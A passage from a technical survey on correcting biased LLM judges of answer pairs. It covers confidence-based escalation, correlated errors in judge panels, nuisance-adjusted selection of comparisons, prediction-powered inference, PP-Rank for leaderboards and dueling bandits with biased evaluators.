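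Suppose 200 comparisons lie above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 10 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 5% and its 90% upper bound is just under 8%, so the threshold passes. If a looser threshold admitted another 50 comparisons with 10 more disagreements, the observed rate would be 8%, but the upper bound would be almost 11%, so that threshold would fail.

If a weaker judge's confidence in its verdict falls below a threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough, the comparison gets no verdict. Jung and colleagues tested this procedure on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in turn and a target of 85% agreement with human preferences. The procedure returned verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random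 splits of the data. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 gave a probability of at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a later reply, reports that this shortcut never met the target on two other datasets, and that learning the confidence score from data made the full procedure more reliable.

The procedure is useful only if confidence tracks correctness. Otherwise, few or no thresholds pass and the judge decides very few comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a correct verdict from Mistral-7B had higher confidence than a wrong one only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. Jung and colleagues ran each comparison five times with different examples of human preferences in the prompt and averaged the results, which reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. They credit the gain to imitating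 different annotators, but examples with random labels reduced the error to 0.113, so most of the gain probably came from averaging over prompts.

Like calibration, the guarantee can fail when a selection rule changes the mix of comparisons. If the judge decides a tenth of the accepted comparisons by length, and is right on 40% of these and 96% of the rest, overall agreement is 90%. If the share decided by length rises to 40%, agreement at the same threshold falls to 74%.

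Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the calibration and test comparisons came from different models, and the guarantee held. They also found that the accepted and rejected pairs had almost the same average length ratio, which is some evidence that length differences weren't producing the confidence. But they didn't report how often the longer answer won among the accepted pairs, the figure that matters for a reward model.

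### Confident mistakes

Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. Across most of the tests, the cues flipped 30% of verdicts with a confidence below 60% but only 3% of those above 90%, so a confidence filter would catch most of these errors.

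Emotional tone was an important exception. When a language model rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and many of the flipped verdicts had been confident. Some of that drop may not be bias, since the rewrites may have made the answers less clear. Invented citations in the better answer also overturned confident verdicts. Better-calibrated models were no less biased.

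Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence filter with a much stronger second judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They accepted verdicts from Jev, a commercial decision model, when its confidence was at least 90%, and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% of comparisons to GPT-6. The two judges together were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's cost.

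The filter caught nearly all of Jev's position errors. Of the 95 pairs on which Jev changed its verdict after a swap, 92 had a confidence below 90%. The same threshold would miss more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips and 70% of those from a Qwen3.5 model, because they started from a verdict with at least 90% confidence.

Style caused more trouble on RM-Bench, where the same answers appear in several styles. Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer did. In the second case, the combined system was right 89.1% of the time, a percentage point below GPT-6 alone but far above Jev alone, which was right about 77% of the time. To match GPT-6, the combined system needed a confidence threshold of 99%, which sent three-quarters of the pairs to GPT-6. Sending comparisons to a second judge can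 therefore correct a bias if the second judge doesn't share it and the first judge isn't too confident.

Li and colleagues' results also show that a threshold chosen on one mix of comparisons can lose accuracy on another. They set the threshold using 96 pairs, two-thirds of them from RewardBench, which has many easy chat questions, and the rest from JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the rule gave a threshold of 70%, which was supposed to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the system gained 0.8 points on new RewardBench pairs but lost 4.8 points on new JudgeBench pairs.

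### When the second judge makes the same mistake

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied the mistakes that a confidence filter is sure to miss. Jev and three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, graded the same essays, dialogues and other answers against written criteria. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked the other three judges' verdicts on them. The other judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If the judges' errors were independent, they would have matched Jev about 50% of the time, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct grade.

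On HealthBench, a dataset of health advice with yes-or-no criteria, the pattern was the same for Jev but weaker for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 44% of the Decider's most confident errors on HealthBench, compared with about 25% expected. On the seven graded datasets, they repeated 86.5%, compared with 48% expected.

An "error" here is a departure from the human grade, which is sometimes doubtful itself. In datasets with several raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors. The judges might have applied the written criteria reasonably, but differently from the raters. For a developer who wants to predict human preferences, these are still errors, and a second judge would rarely reveal them.

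When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these three judges, the best result beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. As in Li and colleagues' study, escalation mainly saved money while keeping roughly the accuracy of the better judge. GPT-6 could correct many of Jev's errors on difficult questions because it was much better at them.

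### What correlation does to a majority vote

Majority voting depends on judges making different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang model majority voting by giving each comparison its own probability q that a juror gets it right. Across comparisons, q follows a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's accuracy. The votes are independent if q is the same for every comparison, and the error correlation is 1 if q is always 0 or 1, because the jurors are then all right or all wrong together.

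For nine jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.39 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 71% |

When the correlation between jurors is 0.7, eight extra jurors raise accuracy by 1 percentage point. On LLMBar, Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated samples from a MiniMax judge, and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. One, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. These judges had little random error for repeated votes to remove.

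Different models have less strongly correlated errors, but the correlation is still large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between k judges into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.39 between judges, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. On each of three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

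Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were most correlated among the best judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

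Wrong reference labels probably explain some of this, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise barely changed the correlation among ten judges built from small open-weight models. But those judges were wrong 37% of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. For judges that are wrong 8% of the time, the same bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

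Adding weaker judges increased independence more than accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% by themselves. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

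Choosing a panel's judges by their measured biases makes more sense than choosing them by developer. Only some of Soumik's judges preferred padded answers, so a panel that mixed those judges with the others could reduce the length bias. The panel would still favour markdown, which four of the five judges preferred.

### A comparison that passes every filter

Suppose a judge with a length bonus of 1.5 and a position term of 1 compares two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are equally good, but one is two units longer. In the second, the answers are equally long, but one is better by 1, so only this pair has a difference in quality worth learning about.

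| | Equal quality, one answer longer | Equal length, one answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 87% | 50% |
| Judge's confidence, ignoring position | 95% | 73% |
| Three judges with this length bonus all agree, ignoring position | 86% | 41% |

Each safeguard is more likely to keep the comparison that length decides. The jurors in the last row share the length bonus but make independent random errors, so voting removes the errors but not the bonus. Judging in both orders removes the effect of position, and a confidence threshold catches random and positional errors when the judge's confidence is low. To catch an error caused by a shared preference for length, tone or formatting, the developer needs a judge without that preference or information from outside the panel.

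## Selection and estimation that allow for a biased judge

Human labels are the obvious source of outside information, but people can label only a small share of the comparisons. A developer can use these few labels to change which comparisons the judge evaluates, making its bias easier to distinguish from human preference, or can keep the selection rule and use the labels to correct the final estimate.

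### Choosing comparisons that separate preference from bias

Du and colleagues change how the comparisons are selected, using a method they call nuisance-adjusted optimal design. In statistics, a nuisance is a quantity that one has to estimate but isn't interested in. The nuisance here is the judge's bias.

The method begins with past comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. From their disagreements it learns a few deviation features, which predict how the judge's log-odds will differ from the human ones. For a new comparison, the model is

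human log-odds = X·θ

judge's log-odds = X·θ + W·a

As before, X is the difference between the two answers' ordinary features. θ contains the weights people give those features, which the reward model should learn. W contains the deviation features, and a contains their weights.

The next step is to work out how much a set of comparisons would reveal about θ. A verdict that would be informative from an unbiased judge may reveal little from a biased one, because a change in a could explain it as well as a change in θ. Du and colleagues subtract the part that the two explanations share:

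remaining information = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the judge's deviation, and C measures how much the two overlap. With one ordinary feature and one deviation feature, all three are single numbers and the formula becomes A − C²/D.

The earlier case with two kinds of pairs, here called P and Q, shows the effect. With one choice of features, each verdict on a P pair contributes 4 to A, 2 to C and 1 to D, while each verdict on a Q pair contributes 1 to A, −2 to C and 4 to D. Based on A alone, P pairs look four times as informative as Q pairs. But a set that contains only P pairs leaves 4 − 2²/1 = 0 per verdict, so the judge adds nothing to what the human labels provide. A set with two P pairs for every Q pair averages 3 for A, 0.67 for C and 2 for D, which leaves 3 − 0.67²/2 ≈ 2.78 per verdict.

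The method then weights this information by how much it affects the final policy, meaning the language model's choice of answers. For example, if all the candidate answers to a prompt are equally long, an error in the weight for length can't change which one the model chooses. The selection rule looks for the set of comparisons with the lowest expected regret, measured against the best policy for human preferences. It gives every candidate comparison a weight between 0 and 1, improves the weights step by step, rounds them to a set of the required size, and swaps comparisons in and out as long as that helps. It fixes the whole set before the judge labels any of it. Finally, the method estimates θ and a jointly from the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

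Xu and colleagues proved that quality cannot be separated from bias when every answer has its own unknown quality and there are no human labels. Their proof does not cover the method of Du and colleagues, which uses human labels and assumes that quality is a weighted sum of features that many answers share, and that a few deviation features describe all of the judge's bias. If length is in both X and W, the judge's verdicts determine only the sum of length's two weights, and the human labels have to determine the split. If W contains every feature in X, the verdicts add no information about human preferences.

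### The Chatbot Arena test

Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with stored verdicts from 17 open-weight judges such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They tested 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 new human labels with 256 to 1,024 new verdicts, and repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data. Every selection rule used the same features, human labels and final fit. The table gives the averages, with regret in thousandths.

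| New data | Regret | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Human labels and the most uncertain comparisons (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Human labels and random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Human labels and the matched design, which ranks by A | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Human labels and D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Human labels and nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.3% |

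The matched design differs from the nuisance-adjusted one only in using the apparent information instead of the remaining information. Allowing for the bias cut regret by 29% and helped in 14 of the 15 splits.

Selecting close pairs (the entropy row) did worse than collecting no new data. The human labels were partly responsible. Adding them alone raised regret from 8.86 to 18.25, presumably because the final fit has no penalty to keep it from overfitting a few noisy labels. Adding comparisons of close pairs as well brought regret somewhat below 18.25, but adding random comparisons instead lowered it far more.

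Most of the improvement over random selection didn't depend on modelling the bias during selection. D-optimal design, a classical method for estimating all the weights in θ precisely, had a regret of 2.45. With 1,024 verdicts and at least 256 human labels, it did slightly better than the nuisance-adjusted design, though not significantly. The adjustment mattered most when human labels were scarce. Compared with the matched design, it cut regret by 50% with 32 human labels and 256 verdicts, but by 15% with 128 human labels and 1,024 verdicts.

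The gain also varied by judge. It was largest for the base version of Llama 3 8B and two Dolphin models. For these three judges, preference and bias overlapped almost completely in the matched design's comparisons. The overlap was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which showed no gain.

The reward model predicted 58.3% of human choices correctly with the nuisance-adjusted design, barely more than the 57.1% with entropy selection. Accuracy is less sensitive than regret because it changes only when the predicted winner changes. The model had only two features per judge, which probably kept its accuracy low whatever the selection rule.

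The regret that Du and colleagues report is a proxy, because they trained no language model and measured regret against a reference reward model that they had fitted to past human labels. They also used these 8,575 past comparisons, which had both human and judge labels, to learn the deviation features, and did not count them in the budgets. A developer with that many human labels could use the reference model itself, whose regret is zero by this measure. The test therefore compares selection rules fairly but is weak evidence that the method saves money.

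With too little past data, the nuisance-adjusted design can do worse than the matched design. Du and colleagues simulated a case with 960 new human labels and 960 new verdicts. When both designs used the true deviation feature, the nuisance-adjusted design had a scaled regret of 0.43, against 1.14 for the matched design. When the feature had to be learned from 240 past comparisons, the nuisance-adjusted design's regret was 1.59 higher than the matched design's. With 960 past comparisons the two were about equal, and with 1,920 the nuisance-adjusted design's regret was 0.45 lower.

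The list of deviation features matters even more. In another simulation, with 3,840 verdicts, the scaled regret was 0.70 with the one correct feature and 0.76 with an unnecessary second one. It was 4.0 with a separate feature for each of the six kinds of comparison, because the verdicts then added nothing. With no deviation feature it was 27.6, although the design's formula predicted that this version would have the lowest regret of the four. It is therefore safer for a developer who is unsure whether a bias exists to include a feature for it, as long as the list stays short.

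### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate without any list of bias features. The judge labels a large number of comparisons, people label a small random sample of the same kind, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off:

corrected average = judge's average over all comparisons + average of (human label − verdict) over the sample

Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People label a random 100 of them and prefer A in 50, while the judge preferred A in 58 of the same 100. The judge overstates A's win rate by 8 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 52%. The correction is the same whether the 8 points come from length, tone or a bias nobody has thought of.

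The human labels alone would give an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. If people and the judge disagree on 20 of the 100 comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the verdicts by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best value here is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 4.0 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 160 labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts replace about 60 human labels.

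*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar gain on real data. The task was to estimate the share of a search engine's top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as having humans label 18 more queries. The verdicts cost $946, which is expensive for that gain, but verdicts on 3,000 queries would have reduced the error almost as much for about $47.

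In a production search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 verdicts from an AI judge to rank three versions, and a live test confirmed the order. The uncorrected verdicts had not separated the versions, because the judge overrated them all by similar amounts.

The judge helps more when its verdicts track human labels more closely. With plenty of verdicts and the best λ, the correction removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0.37 in the invented example. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers the correction worthwhile from about 0.4 upwards and a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

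Arawjo warns against testing for significance on uncorrected scores, even from a judge that agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives in the simulations were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge produces too little noise to hide a small bias.

An even simpler way to use the verdicts may be to group items by them before sampling items for human labeling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers or pairs of answers into ten bins by automatic score, drew a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best simple correction with the scores then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, so sorting and correcting evidently draw on much of the same information.

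Giving some bins more labels than others was riskier. It produced larger gains in some datasets, but it increased the error when confident scores led to fewer labels in bins where human opinions still varied. A more accurate average for each system also didn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias in the average verdict but not in the individual verdicts. That is enough for a win rate or a leaderboard, but a reward model trained on the same verdicts in the usual way would still learn the judge's preference for longer answers.

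### When a rule also selects the human labels

Ordinary prediction-powered inference also requires a random human-labelled sample. Platforms that rank models by human votes often don't have one, because they choose which models people compare, partly to settle close rankings. Their rankings can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model's plausible ranks on the Arena site's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ranged from 1st to 29th.

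Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the selection by dividing each label by the probability that the rule would pick that comparison. Farquhar and colleagues' weights for training examples use the same principle. Suppose 500 comparisons between models A and B involve coding questions, on which people prefer A 80% of the time, and another 500 involve chat questions, on which they prefer A 40% of the time. A's true win rate is 60%. The rule picks each coding comparison with probability 0.02 and each chat comparison with probability 0.18, so people label about 10 coding and 90 chat comparisons. The plain average of their labels is 44%. With weighting, each coding label counts for 50 comparisons and each chat label for about 5.6, and the average returns to 60%.

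The correction for the judge's bias needs the same weights. Suppose the judge picks A in 90% of the coding comparisons and 60% of the chat ones, for an overall figure of 75%. Most of the human labels come from chat, where the judge is off by 20 points, so the unweighted correction is −19 points and the result is 56%. The weighted correction is −15 points, which gives 60%.

But weighting adds noise. The 10 coding labels carry half of the total weight, so an estimate from the human labels has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 5 for a random sample of 100.

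Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, combines the two corrections. For the win rate of one pair of models, and slightly simplified, its estimate is

λ × (judge's average on prompts without human labels) + average over rounds of (human label − λ × verdict) / π

In each round, people compare one pair of models, and π is the probability that the rule selects this pair. Rounds with any other pair count as zero in the second average. For a ranking, PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equations that determine the Bradley-Terry scores. It sets λ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. With enough data, adding the judge therefore never makes the estimates noisier overall.

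### How PP-Rank performed

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on stored answers from ten models, with 10,000 rounds of simulated human votes and verdicts on another 30,000 prompts. They tried four selection rules, each of which picked a random pair 10% of the time. For each rule, they calculated 90% confidence intervals for the difference in score between the two models in each of the 45 pairs, and recorded how often the interval contained the true difference. The table gives the lowest rate among the 45 pairs, which should be close to 0.90.

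| Selection rule | Human labels, unweighted | Human labels, weighted | PPI++, unweighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the current top five | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Pairs with the closest scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena's rule from 2024 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A variant of Arena's rule from 2025 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

Without weights, adding the judge made the intervals less reliable under all four rules, probably because PPI++ then measures the judge's error on the selected pairs but applies it to an average over all pairs. The loss of reliability was small under Arena's 2024 rule, which chooses pairs almost uniformly.

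PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with weighted human labels alone. With the top-five rule, it recovered the exact ranking in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for the human labels alone. In a separate test, the selection rule concentrated on pairs that could settle which model was best, and the share of trials in which the best model was correctly certified rose from 52% to 74%.

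The random 10% of rounds is essential. Under the top-five rule, a pair that includes a weaker model has a 1 in 450 chance of being selected, so each human label on it gets a weight of 450, compared with about 11 for a pair from the top five. In 10,000 rounds, people label each of these pairs only about 22 times. A good judge helps most on these pairs, because the large weight multiplies the difference between the human label and the judge's verdict instead of the label itself.

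These tests used votes from a reward model in place of human votes because the dataset contained no human comparisons. The ten judges whose scores Sargent and colleagues averaged may share some of that reward model's preferences. If so, real voters would agree with the judges less, and the gains would be smaller.

### Why some random human sampling must remain

A better judge lets a platform spend less on random comparisons, which often involve expensive models. PP-Rank estimates the lowest sampling probability that would keep the results as precise as those from weighted human labels at the original probability. Sargent and colleagues simulated this with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens and a selection rule that favored the cheapest pair.

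Mixing the judge's probabilities with those of a misleading predictor reduced the cost savings. Costs fell by 52.6% when the judge gave the true human probabilities, by 40.7% when its probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, by 14.3% at a correlation of 0.71, and by 2.0% at 0.32. With an uninformative judge, they fell by 0.2%. Large savings therefore require an excellent judge, and the developer needs human labels to know whether the judge is that good.

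PP-Rank would need no human labels if the judge reproduced every individual human preference. Real preferences are noisy, and Sargent and colleagues prove a limit for that case. If the probability of selecting some pair of models falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate, in which four times as many rounds halve the error, though the proof allows slower improvement. The number of human labels on the pair then grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A fixed judge can't make up for the missing labels, because only human labels on that pair show how far the judge differs from people on it.

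Selection rules that never pick some pairs, such as Muldrew and colleagues', don't meet this requirement. A developer who wants to correct the results later has to add some random selection at the start and record the selection probabilities.

### Corrections for one model may not suit another

A correction also needs to fit the models under comparison. For judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, a formula from epidemiology recovers a model's true accuracy:

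true accuracy = (share of answers passed − false-pass rate) / J

The false-pass rate is the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes, and J is the share of correct answers it passes minus the false-pass rate. The judge in the earlier example passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.6. If it passes 56% of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.56 − 0.20)/0.6 = 60%. But if the judge is more lenient with this model and passes 30% of its incorrect answers, J is 0.5 and the true accuracy is 52%. The smaller J is, the more an error in the assumed false-pass rate distorts the estimate.

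A judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks, so rates measured once may not work for every model. Fiedler gives an example from a set of biology questions on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates put it 33.0 points behind (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

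Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points missed the true value. Sharing labels between models doesn't avoid the problem either, because Fiedler proves that PPI++ then reduces to the formula above with λ fixed at 1/J.

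Using shared rates was still misleading on mathematics questions, even though the judge's J didn't differ significantly between the two models. Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points, but the corrected estimate put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are nearly tied, a test that finds no difference in J is therefore weak evidence that shared rates are safe to use. Collecting human labels for each model is safer, but it makes every new leaderboard entry more expensive.

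### Biased evaluators in dueling bandits

Dueling bandits are a family of problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one an evaluator prefers, and tries to pick good options while it learns. The selection rule and the correction then work together from round to round. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, give each evaluator a number η, the probability that its verdict matches the true outcome. If one option truly beats another with probability p, the evaluator picks it with probability

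ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

If η is known, the learner can solve the formula for p. If an evaluator with η = 0.8 picks an option 62% of the time, then p = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70%. An evaluator with η = 0.2 would pick the same option 38% of the time, which also gives p = 70%. A reliably contrary evaluator is as useful as a reliably accurate one, and only an evaluator with η near 0.5 is useless. The divisor, 2η − 1, plays the same role as J.

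Tang and colleagues' selection rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated performance, with a larger margin where the evaluators were less informative, and picks the two options with the highest totals. Its average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds.

When η is unknown, the learner starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the options from the current η values and estimating the η values from the options. Tang and colleagues prove that regret stays of the same order, plus a bounded error. In their experiments, the methods reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with existing ones.

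The verdicts alone aren't enough to fit the unknown-η version, though. Replacing every η with 1 − η and every p with 1 − p leaves all the probabilities in the model unchanged, so a panel that is mostly right and a panel that is mostly wrong can produce the same data. The choice between the two has to come from the initial guess.

A single η also can't describe a length bias. In the earlier example with a quality gap of 1 and a length bonus of 1.5, people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and the judge picks it 92% of the time when it is also longer. No value of η can produce 92%, because the formula only gives values between 27% and 73% for this quality gap. Tang and colleagues' model fits careless or contrary evaluators better than it fits an AI judge that favors some feature.

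An earlier paper, *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022), does tie the bias to a feature. In each round the learner picks one action and sees its value plus a fixed bonus or penalty for the action's group. If the bias makes an action from the favoured group look better than the truly best one, a learner that ignores the bias can keep choosing the wrong action, and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the learner corrects for the bias, its worst-case regret grows only as T^(2/3), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. That is still faster than the √T growth in Tang and colleagues' setting, because the learner has to try some actions that help only to measure the bias. It can separate the bias from an action's value because that value is a weighted sum of known features, the same assumption that helps Du and colleagues.

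### What each method needs

The methods demand different things from a developer, and the cheapest in human labels makes the strongest assumption about the bias.

| Method | Human labels | Selection probabilities | Assumption about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance-adjusted design (Du and colleagues) | Many past labels and some new ones | Not required | A short list of features covers it |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample from the comparisons under study | Equal for all comparisons | None |
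| PP-Rank (Sargent and colleagues) | Some for every pair of models, throughout | On record and always above zero | None |
| Correction with the judge's error rates | A set for each model | Not required if the rates hold for the answers under study | The rates are the same in the labelled set and the answers under study |
| Bandit with agreement rates (Tang and colleagues) | None, if the initial guess is sound | Not required | One agreement rate per evaluator, for all comparisons |

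Of these methods, PP-Rank fits a leaderboard best, because the platform already collects human votes and controls the selection probabilities. Training a reward model is a harder case. Nuisance-adjusted design addresses it directly, but needs many past labels and a good list of features. A developer who knows that length is the main problem could measure its effect more easily by having the judge evaluate short and long versions of the same content.

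Human labels also go out of date when a pipeline repeats. Divekar notes that the correction can fail if the human-labelled examples and the judged ones come from different distributions. In a training loop, each round changes the answers, so a correction estimated on the first round's answers may not fit later ones. The developer would need a new random sample of human labels each round, or at least often enough to notice when the judge's errors change.
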